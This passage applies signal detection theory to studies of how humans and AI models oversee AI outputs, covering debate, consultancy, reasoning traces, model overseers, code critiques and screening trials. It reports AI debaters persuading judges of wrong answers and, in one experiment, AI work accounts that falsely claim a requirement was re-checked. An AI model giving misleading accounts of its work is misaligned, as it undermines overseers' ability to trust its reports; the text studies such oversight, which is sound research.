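The judge is right whenever she finds more evidence of a fault in the wrong argument than in the right one. On average, she finds d′ more in the wrong argument. The evidence from each argument has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two independent arguments has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or √2. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore Φ(d′/√2), and solving for d′ gives the formula. The same relationship converts d′ to the area under the ROC curve.

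An accuracy of 84% gives a d′ of 1.41. In a consultancy, the judge accepts or rejects a single adviser's answer, so the usual formula for d′ applies. Wrong consultants won 40% of the time in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, so judges rejected 60% of wrong answers (the hit rate). If half the consultants had the right answer, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges also rejected 12% of right answers (the false-alarm rate). These rates give a d′ of 1.43 and a criterion of 0.46, which means judges leaned towards believing the consultant.

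By this measure, judges in debates were no better at judging each argument than judges in consultancies. They did better mainly because they heard two arguments. A judge with a d′ of 1.43 would get 76% of consultancies right if she did not lean towards acceptance. She would get 84% right if she could compare two opposing arguments. Removing the lean towards acceptance therefore accounts for about 2 points of debate's 10-point lead, and hearing the second argument accounts for the other 8.

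The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, judges with no preference for either position, and two arguments that give independent evidence. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the debaters discuss the same question and respond to each other. Judges in consultancies also see both answers, so they may already guess part of the other side's argument. If the second argument only repeated what a judge could infer from the first, an accuracy of 84% would imply a d′ of 1.99 per argument instead of 1.41.

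The estimates are also imprecise. Under the original assumptions, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ per argument runs from about −0.70 to 0.65, so opponents may have made each argument considerably easier to judge. In support of this possibility, judges in debates made better decisions than judges in consultancies, even though they saw less of the story on average (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

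### The argument or the decision

The result changes if we measure how well the whole procedure separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an AI system proposes an answer, and the judge rejects it if she finds the argument for the other answer more convincing. If she is right 84% of the time and favours neither side, she rejects 84% of wrong proposals and 16% of right ones. Her d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or 1.99, which is 0.56 higher than in consultancy.

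The table gives both versions of d′ for debate. The values come from applying the formulas to the published rates.

| Advisers | Accuracy, consultancy | d′, consultancy | Accuracy, debate | d′ per argument, debate | d′ per decision, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 1.43 | 84% | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 1.77 | 78% | 1.09 | 1.54 |
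| Optimized language models (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | at least 1.54 | 88% | 1.66 | 2.35 |

The d′ of 1.54 for consultancy in Khan and colleagues' study is a minimum. It assumes that the judges, who were 78% accurate, had no bias towards accepting or rejecting answers, and biased judges would need a higher d′ to be that accurate. The judges did badly when the consultant was wrong, which suggests that they were biased towards accepting. If they rejected 67% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones, for example, their d′ in consultancy would be about 1.67, the same as the d′ per argument in debate.

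An employer who wants correct decisions should use d′ per decision, and so should a developer who turns each verdict into a training reward for a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) evaluates debate for this purpose, with a weaker model judging a stronger one's answers.

A researcher who wants to know whether opponents expose flaws that judges would otherwise miss should use d′ per argument. The answer matters in practice because, if the benefit comes only from hearing both sides, two advisers could write separately without responding to each other, which would be simpler and quicker. There is some evidence for this from experiments with language models as judges. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. The debaters wrote simultaneously,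 so in a one-round debate neither could answer the other. A trial with human judges could test this directly by adding a group that reads two independently written arguments.

Whether debate helps also depends on how well the advisers argue. When GPT-4 argued alone, it was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges rejected 87% of its wrong answers and 26% of its right ones, so they leaned towards rejection. Debate gave no improvement. Khan and colleagues, using a language model as the judge, found that accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters became more persuasive. Debate may therefore become more useful as AI systems become more persuasive, at least when debaters can quote a source that the judge trusts.

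### When the judge knows which answer the AI prefers

In these experiments, the judge had no reason to expect one debater to be right more often than the other. In practice, an overseer usually sees the AI system's answer first and knows that the system is right most of the time. Choosing the opposing answer then means rejecting the AI's output, so blanket skepticism is possible again.

Kenton and colleagues studied this situation using language models as judges. In open consultancy, the AI adviser argues for the answer it prefers. In open debate, one debater argues for its preferred answer and an equally capable opponent argues for the other answer. The preferred answer was right on 88% of questions about a hidden article, 84% of questions with no article and 71% of questions with images.

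Judges followed the AI's preferred answer less often in open debate than in open consultancy. They were much more accurate when that answer was wrong and somewhat less accurate when it was right. Hits (rejecting a wrong answer) and false alarms (rejecting a right one) both rose, as they do when judges lower their criterion for rejecting an answer.

The larger change for wrong answers does not by itself show a gain in sensitivity, because a lenient judge who lowers her criterion for rejecting answers increases her rejection rate more for wrong answers than for right ones. With d′ fixed at 1, for example, she could go from rejecting 26% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones to rejecting 50% and 16%. If the AI were right 88% of the time, her accuracy would fall from 87% to 80%. Kenton and colleagues found lower accuracy in open debate on the questions about a hidden article, where the AI was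 right 88% of the time.

A criterion shift may not be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues also report that, in open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. If the two rates were exactly equal, d′ was zero. Lowering the criterion alone would then have raised hits and false alarms by the same amount, so a larger rise in hits would mean that debate had also improved sensitivity. The paper shows the separate rates only in a chart, without the numbers needed to calculate how much sensitivity and the criterion each changed.

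### Opposing arguments before a conversation

Recchia and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with 192 people, who knew that the language model was usually right. About half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. The others went straight to the conversation.

Before and after the conversation, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Recchia and colleagues converted these probabilities to log-odds and measured how far people moved towards the model's answer. Reading both arguments weakened the model's influence. The average movement was 1.07 among people who had read them and 1.60 among the others, which would take someone who started at 50% to about 74% and 83% respectively.

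The arguments may have made people less likely to follow the model whether or not it was right, which would be a criterion shift. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would help people follow right answers more than wrong ones, but the interaction was not significant (p = 0.48). Following the model less often would still increase accuracy on the questions it got wrong, because more people would keep or switch to the other answer.

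The arguments may instead have improved discernment. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read them were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no corresponding loss of accuracy when it was right. The non-significant interaction is only weak evidence against this reading. It was estimated at 0.25, and its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.7. That margin is as large as the average difference between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, so the experiment could have missed a substantial improvement.

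Overall accuracy slightly supports the second reading. People were right 73% of the time with the arguments and 69% without them, although the difference was not significant. A lower criterion alone should have reduced accuracy, because the model was right three quarters of the time.

The published totals also allow a rough estimate of d′. If the two groups were the same size and rejected right answers equally often, both had a false-alarm rate of about 18%, and they caught about 46% of wrong answers with the arguments and 30% without. With the arguments, d′ would then rise from 0.39 to 0.81 and c would fall from 0.73 to 0.51. But the interval for the gain in d′ runs from about 0 to 0.9, even before accounting for each person answering several questions. The estimate also depends on false alarms not having risen with the arguments.

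People who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities than the other group, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329, where lower is better. The other group trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. The result could reverse with a less reliable model.

### Judges with strong prior beliefs

Overseers often have opinions about the work they check. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people disagree. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 with skeptical views. Participants judged whether specific claims about it were true, before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

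Final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report the results separately for right and wrong consultants, so readers can calculate how consultancy changed d′ and c. Before the sessions, judges disagreed with 61% of the wrong positions that consultants would argue for and 38% of the right ones. Afterwards, they rejected 37% of the wrong positions and 16% of the right ones.

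These rates give a d′ of 0.58 before consultancy and 0.67 after it, while c rose from 0.01 to 0.66. Consultancy therefore made judges much more willing to accept whatever the consultant argued, but hardly improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones. Like blanket skepticism, this is a criterion shift, but in the opposite direction.

Debate raised the accuracy of judges' decisions from 63.2% to 70.1%, which corresponds to an increase in d′ per decision from 0.67 to 1.05. The next table compares the two formats after the sessions, grouped by the judges' prior beliefs.

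| | All judges | Mainstream | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong consultants rejected | 37% | 29% | 47% |
| Right consultants rejected | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| d′, consultancy | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| c, consultancy | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy, debate | 70.1% | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| d′ per argument, debate | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| d′ per decision, debate | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.99 |

Across all judges, d′ per argument was again about the same in debate as in consultancy, while d′ per decision was higher in debate. If we treat all sessions as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.24 to 0.39 per argument and 0.03 to 0.74 per decision. These intervals are probably too narrow, because each person judged several claims. Judges brought their own knowledge to both formats, and hearing a second argument does not double that knowledge, so the forced-choice formula fits less well here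 than for the hidden stories.

Mainstream judges did 15.2 percentage points better with debate than with consultancy, while skeptical judges did 4.7 points better. Only the improvement among mainstream judges was significant, but the interaction between prior beliefs and format was not (p = 0.13), so the results do not show that debate helped mainstream judges more. The two groups did about equally well with debate. Their results differed mainly in consultancy, where mainstream judges more often believed consultants who were wrong.

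Judges with strong initial opinions also benefited from debate. Judges whose first answer was right were less likely to switch to a wrong one after debate than after consultancy, whatever their initial confidence. Of those who started out at least 70% confident, 13% switched after debate and 27% after consultancy.

### A human trial from 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each participant judged only one topic. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each group started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Unlike in the story experiments, the debaters had no hidden text they could quote to the judge with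 verification.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In the consultancy group, accuracy changed from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant.

This is weaker evidence for debate than the two p-values suggest. The debate group started below chance, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had forgotten their first answer and guessed. Comparing final accuracies is more informative. The percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, which gives debate's 9-point lead a 95% interval from about −6 to 24.

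As a forced choice, 57.6% corresponds to a d′ of only 0.27 per argument, with an interval that includes zero. Another group did somewhat better, reaching 63% after reading a debate and before discussing it with each other. Both results are well below the 84% and 88% judges reached on the hidden stories. One likely reason is that judges in this trial could not check claims against quotations from a source. Kenton and colleagues found a similar difference with model judges. Debate clearly beat answering without help when debaters could quote an article the judge could not see, but it gave little or no advantage on other questions.

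Carro and colleagues also tested ways to combine several people's judgments. When they weighted each person's vote by their confidence after the debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. Weighting by confidence makes sense because confident judgments were more often right. Among participants who had read debates, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% for those who were at least 75% confident. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern on the hidden stories, where judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time.

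Language model judges benefited less consistently. Without instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though its drop was not statistically significant. A company that wants to replace human judges with a model therefore has to test the one it plans to use.

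## Explanations, reasoning traces and other help from AI

Most AI help for overseers is simpler than a debate, which gives the judge a second argument to compare with the first. The system may explain its answer or show the reasoning it wrote before answering, or a second model may flag or describe faults. Each kind of help adds evidence to what the overseer already has, and signal detection theory gives an upper limit on how much it can improve her decisions.

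### The most that an aid can add

The limit for confidence displays applies to any AI aid. If an overseer with a sensitivity of d′₁ and an aid with a sensitivity of d′₂ make independent errors, the best they can do together is:

combined d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

To reach this limit, she weights each piece of evidence by its d′ and adds the two. The average bad output then scores d′₁² + d′₂² higher than the average good one, because each source contributes its gap, d′, times its weight, also d′. The weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(d′₁² + d′₂²), and dividing the total gap by this gives the formula.

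The overseer in the running example, with a d′ of 1.09, could reach 1.54 with an equally good aid whose errors are uncorrelated with the overseer's. If their errors have a correlation of r, the combined d′ is the overseer's d′ times √(2 ÷ (1 + r)). That gives 1.26 when r is 0.5, and when r is 1 the aid adds nothing. Explanations are vulnerable to this problem because they often come from the model that gave the answer. A model that has misread a question will probably misread it again when it explains its answer.

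The formula also assumes that the aid shows how strong its evidence is, but many aids only give a yes-or-no flag. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible result with such a flag and found that it is close to √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂). The table applies both formulas to an overseer with a d′ of 1.09.

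| Aid's d′ | Better of the two alone | Together, if the aid gives a graded score | Together, if the aid gives only a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.28 | 2.13 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.03 |

Combining a person with an aid is most worthwhile when the two are about equally good. If the aid is much better, the person adds almost nothing, even when she does everything right.

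A flag raises her sensitivity by changing her criterion, c, from one output to the next. Suppose half the outputs are bad, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and she and the aid would each reject 71% of bad outputs and 29% of good ones when working alone. She should lower c by 0.81 when the aid flags an output and raise it by 0.81 when it does not. She will then reject 91% of the bad outputs and 60% of the good ones that are flagged, and 40% of the bad outputs and 9% of the good ones that are not. Overall, she rejects 76% of bad outputs and 24% of good ones, which gives the d′ of 1.42 in the table.

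She also has to shift her criterion by the right amount. Meyer and Kuchar show that someone who trusts an aid too much performs like the aid alone, and someone who trusts it too little performs like herself alone. A good overseer who trusts a valid but weak aid too much can therefore do worse than she would without it, and one who trusts a very good aid too little can do worse than the aid would alone. In most of the earlier experiments they review, people shifted their criterion less than they should have. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, also found that people who were poor at a classification task relied too little on a much better system.

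### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues tested how different explanations affect people who can't check an answer themselves. High school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to entrance-exam problems that were too hard for most of them. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Participants saw the answer alone or with one of four additions: the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. Other models wrote the summaries and the explanations.

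About 25 people saw each version. The values of d′ and c come from applying the formulas to the published acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Explanation in favour | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
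| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |

In the table, people who saw the full trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the two-sided explanation. The two groups differed mainly in their criterion. The trace made people readier to accept answers, while the two-sided explanation left them about as cautious as people who saw no explanation. These results do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and that the others mainly persuaded people to accept answers.

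People who saw the two-sided explanation, the summary or the full trace accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. The changes were smaller with the summary than with the two-sided explanation, and the full trace's advantage on wrong answers was only 0.2 percentage points. The paper nevertheless argues that only the two-sided explanation improved on the answer alone in both ways.

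Palod and colleagues also rely on false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was lowest for the two-sided explanation, at 40.9%, compared with 41.9% for the trace. False trust falls when people accept fewer answers. If the people who saw the trace had been as cautious as those who saw both sides, and their d′ had stayed the same, their false trust would have been about 40.3%.

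None of these differences is well established. If the judgments are independent, the gain in d′ over no explanation has a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.89 for the two-sided explanation and from −0.09 to 0.93 for the trace. Their d′ values could differ by about half a unit in either direction. Even the difference in their criteria, 0.20, has an interval that includes zero. The paper reports no significance tests in its results.

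A two-sided explanation can help only if the case against a wrong answer is more convincing than the case against a right one. The AI has to argue against every answer, even a correct one. In a published example, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but none that the solution contained. If people learn to recognize such filler, they can take it as a sign that the answer is right, but otherwise it gives them a reason to doubt everything.

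The participants' ratings suggest why traces did not help more. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that they found the trace helpful for 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so finding a trace helpful was only weak evidence that the answer was right. Yet participants relied on it heavily, accepting 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not.

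### Helping people check for themselves

AI can also help an overseer investigate an answer, rather than explain it to her. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge answers to 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. About half of them also received a research guide written by the same model, with a ranked list of questions to look into. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the first item on the list was to look up the two candidate verbs, one of which means "scream".

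The guides did not help. Participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without, and the published standard deviations imply that any benefit was probably no larger than about one percentage point. Neither group did better than someone would have by copying every answer from GPT-4.

An exploratory analysis found that people with guides moved as far towards the model's answer as people without them when the answer was wrong, but less far when it was right. The gap for right answers was roughly 0.22 in log-odds, the difference between 80% and 76% confidence. This is a small loss of discernment rather than blanket skepticism.

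The loss may not be a general effect of such guides. The 67 people in the first wave of the study were significantly less accurate with guides (72% against 74%). The loss did not appear among the 39 in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for most correct answers and could stop researching once they had reached a conclusion. The second wave was smaller, so chance may also explain the difference.

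The quality of the guides was also a problem. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert. The rest took up time that participants could have spent following their own doubts. Another ten people, who saw neither GPT-4's answers nor the guides, got 73% right using only web searches. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study.

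Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong argument usually contains many true statements, and confirming each of them may have made the conclusion seem more credible to participants. Help with checking can raise sensitivity only if it directs people to the claims the answer depends on.

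A more radical option is to withhold the AI's answer. Benk and Miller did this in their word-puzzle experiment with a "hypothesis-driven" group, which had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Three other groups saw a recommendation. One saw nothing else, another also saw an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and the third could also explore alternative interpretations. A control group had no AI help. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present.

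Compared with the control group, c (here, reluctance to report a theme) was 0.19 lower with the recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with the added explanation and 0.21 lower with the added exploration tools. It was 0.09 lower in the hypothesis-driven group, but that difference was not significant. Adding an explanation therefore did not reduce the shift toward reporting themes and may have increased it.

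Benk and Miller conclude that the hypothesis-driven design preserves people's own standard of evidence. The data don't fully support this, because the interval for that group runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes a shift as large as the one from recommendations. People in the control group were also very reluctant to report themes, with a c of about 1.16. Recommendations moved people towards neutral, which is not necessarily harmful. People who explored without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, with no significant difference in accuracy or d′.

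### When the overseer is a model

Developers increasingly use one model to check another, and the checker often reads the first model's account of its work. Chen and colleagues varied these accounts in their restaurant experiment with five model overseers. The shortest was a four-step summary. A longer one listed each of the customer's requirements as satisfied. The longest added a claim that a particular requirement had been re-examined, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation broke that requirement. The table combines the results for all five models when the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

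| Account of the work | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Every requirement in turn | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, with a claim of re-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Detailed accounts made the overseers more suspicious but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. According to the formulas, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the overseers' criterion shifted, not because they lost ability.

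The estimates of sensitivity are less precise than the table suggests, because the overseers caught almost every error. When given the most detailed accounts, they judged about 285 wrong recommendations and missed none. If d′ had fallen by 0.4, they would have been expected to miss only about three.

In about 60% of false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. That reason disappeared when Chen and colleagues added the restaurant's name to each review. With the most detailed accounts, the false-alarm rate in the worst-affected model, Qwen3, fell from 96% to 65%. But even with the names, three of the five models rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew more detailed. Many of their remaining reasons treated a requirement as broken merely because no review confirmed it was met.

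The other two overseers, both versions of Claude Opus, showed no significant change with more detail. Qwen3's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one, so a company could not find the false alarms by having a person review only the low-confidence rejections.

Chen and colleagues tested only models, and people may react differently. In the study by Palod and colleagues, full reasoning traces appeared to make people more willing to accept answers, the opposite of what happened with the models. The tasks and traces also differed, so the comparison does not show that people and models differ. But it does mean a company cannot use a model overseer's reaction to predict how its human reviewers will respond to the same display.

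### Critiques of code

An aid that describes faults can point the overseer to evidence she would have missed, but it can also invent faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI studied this trade-off in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), using CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on code produced by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one as if they had found it in a review, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would score well.

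CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But the models produced many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one.

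A criterion produces the same trade-off, and McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust it. Their software generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total score, which is a quality score plus a bonus for each passage criticized. A larger bonus produces longer critiques that report more real faults and more invented ones. They do not know which setting would be best for training a model.

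They also had contractors start from a critique by CriticGPT, which the contractors could edit. Contractors often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. No setting of the length bonus let the model do as well by itself, so in signal detection terms the person and the model together were on a higher ROC curve than the model alone. This is good evidence that people could tell many of the model's real findings from its invented ones.

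The comparison with people working alone is less clear. With the critic's help, contractors wrote more thorough critiques but also included more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Both hits and false alarms rose, so discernment may or may not have improved. A false-alarm rate would help settle this, but there is no natural way to calculate one for comments, because nobody can count the bugs a reviewer could have invented but didn't.

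The larger gap is that both sets of test code contained only programs with known bugs, so the study could not measure how often a critic's invented bug would lead reviewers to reject good code.

Another result from the study has the same limitation. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated as flawless, most of it not code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The critic may have pointed out real faults, or the critiques may have made reviewers readier to find fault. Without an independent judgment of the answers, the two percentages do not distinguish between these explanations.

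### Fact-checks of headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed each of 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false political headlines. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, participants saw the headlines alone, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, with a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-checks, or with fact-checks by humans.

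ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. It labelled three of the true headlines as true, four as false and 13 as unsure. The four true headlines labelled as false are cases where the aid reported a fault that wasn't there, and they give it a false-alarm rate of 20%. A reader who disbelieved every headline labelled false and believed all the others would have had a d′ of 2.12.

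Yet ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve people's discernment, which DeVerna and colleagues measured as the share of true headlines believed minus the share of false ones believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who always saw these fact-checks than in the control group (interval −10.0 to 0.9). Fact-checks by people raised it by 18.1 points, mainly because participants believed more of the true headlines. Belief in false headlines hardly changed, so testing people only on false headlines would have missed most of the benefit.

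ChatGPT's mistakes did some of the harm. When it labelled a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. Participants also had no way to know that "unsure" was good evidence of truth in this set, where 13 of the 15 headlines with that verdict were true. They would have had to learn this from feedback, as people in Li and Steyvers's experiment learned what confidence scores meant.

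The experiment does not show that people ignore fact-checks because an AI wrote them, since the AI and human fact-checks also differed in accuracy and wording. Participants also knew when ChatGPT was the source, while those who saw human fact-checks learned only that they would receive fact-checking information. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT 3.5, but readers would still have to judge correctly how much to rely on its verdicts.

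*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that the form of help mattered when people rated the factual accuracy of sentences. It examined cases in which the AI assistant was not very confident. Raters who saw the assistant's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, or with its confidence, tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing verdicts seemed to reduce this tendency, but when the assistant was right, these raters did no better than raters without help. Search results alone made no difference whether the assistant was right or wrong, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored them.

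### More cancers found with no more false alarms

The clearest success for AI help comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

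The radiologists were judging mammograms, not AI outputs, so a hit is a cancer detected at screening, and a false alarm is the recall of a woman who does not have cancer. Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", so in this trial the word refers to a percentage, not d′. "Specificity" is the share of women without cancer who are not recalled.

| | Standard screening | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
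| Cancers detected at screening (hits) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women recalled (false alarms) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| d′ | 2.81 | 3.03 |
| c | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Hits rose without an increase in false alarms, so discernment improved. The gain in d′ is 0.22, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.42. This gain is smaller than several of those estimated from small experiments, but it comes from a randomized trial in real use, where cancers occurred at their natural frequency.

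*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 women in a breast-screening trial. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without it, but the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The recall rates alone might have suggested greater caution. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in the full trial the share of recalls that turned out to be cancer was 19% higher with AI.

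The hit rates depend on how the trial established who had cancer. It counted cancers found at screening and those diagnosed later, between screening rounds or within two years. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, or roughly 75 more in total. But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 cancers diagnosed between screenings with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

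Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light during the follow-up without AI. In the control group, a woman with such a cancer counts as healthy and correctly cleared, so the published hit rates may understate how many more cancers readers could detect with AI. Early detection may not have benefited every patient, however, since some of these cancers might never have caused harm.

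Several conditions favoured the combination of people and AI in this trial. The radiologists were already good at the task, and the AI system examined the mammograms rather than only explaining an earlier answer. The trial also used the system's graded risk scores to assign the more suspicious images to two readers, so part of the benefit may have come from better use of the radiologists' time. Their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial tested triage and marking together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

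The Korean study AI-STREAM is closer to the case of one overseer with an aid, because a single radiologist reads each mammogram in the Korean programme. The systematic review reports that detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, and recalls did not change significantly.

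## Setting the rejection threshold and re-testing in use

In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers without recalling more healthy women. More often, an intervention makes overseers catch more errors but also reject more good work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many outputs are bad and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missed errors are harmful enough, an employer should want overseers to reject more readily, even if they get no better at telling good outputs from bad.

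### Where the threshold belongs

An overseer who has examined an output has some idea of how likely it is to be bad. The expected loss from accepting it is that probability times the loss from a miss. The expected loss from rejecting it is the probability that it is good times the loss from a false alarm. She should reject it when accepting has the higher expected loss, which happens when the odds that it is bad exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

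By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the odds before she looked, P(bad) ÷ P(good), times a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more often evidence of that strength occurs among bad outputs than among good ones. She should therefore reject when the likelihood ratio is higher than:

β = [P(good) ÷ P(bad)] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

This is the same β that older studies report. If both humps are bell curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a distance x above their midpoint is d′ × x. The best criterion is therefore:

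c = ln β ÷ d′

In an example from Meyer and Kuchar, d′ is 1 and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. If signals and noise are equally common, β is 0.5 and the best c is −0.69.

Douer and Meyer write the formula with a separate value for each of the four outcomes, so the cost of a miss is the difference in value between missing a bad output and catching it. If a wrong tax answer costs $420 when it reaches the client and $20 to redo when the reviewer catches it, a miss costs $400. If needlessly redoing a right answer also costs $20, a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm.

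Few overseers could apply a value of c directly, but overseers can work with a probability. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, they should reject any output whose chance of being bad is above 1 ÷ (1 + k). This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad, about 5% when a miss is 20 times as bad, and about 1% when it is 100 times as bad.

Telling people the consequences of each kind of error may not be enough. Meyer and Kuchar cite experiments on industrial inspection, dental images and military targets in which people adjusted their threshold less than the base rate and the consequences of errors warranted, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". An employer can avoid relying on this adjustment by asking overseers for probabilities and setting the threshold herself.

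Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a version of this with 290 people who looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. In one condition, groups of nine missed 28% of the cancerous cells when they voted yes or no. Another group gave probabilities, which the researchers averaged and recalibrated using images with known answers. With this method, the miss rate was about 9% and the false alarm rate was about 3%.

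### What the warning and the training cost

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad and overseers have the same hit and false-alarm rates as in the running example. A trained overseer misses 16 bad outputs and rejects 133 good ones. The weighted total of her errors is 149 if a miss counts as one false alarm, and 1,733 if it counts as 100.

| | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 50 | Miss costs 100 |
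|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 210 | 590 | 1,190 | 2,190 |
| Warning | 345 | 573 | 933 | 1,533 |
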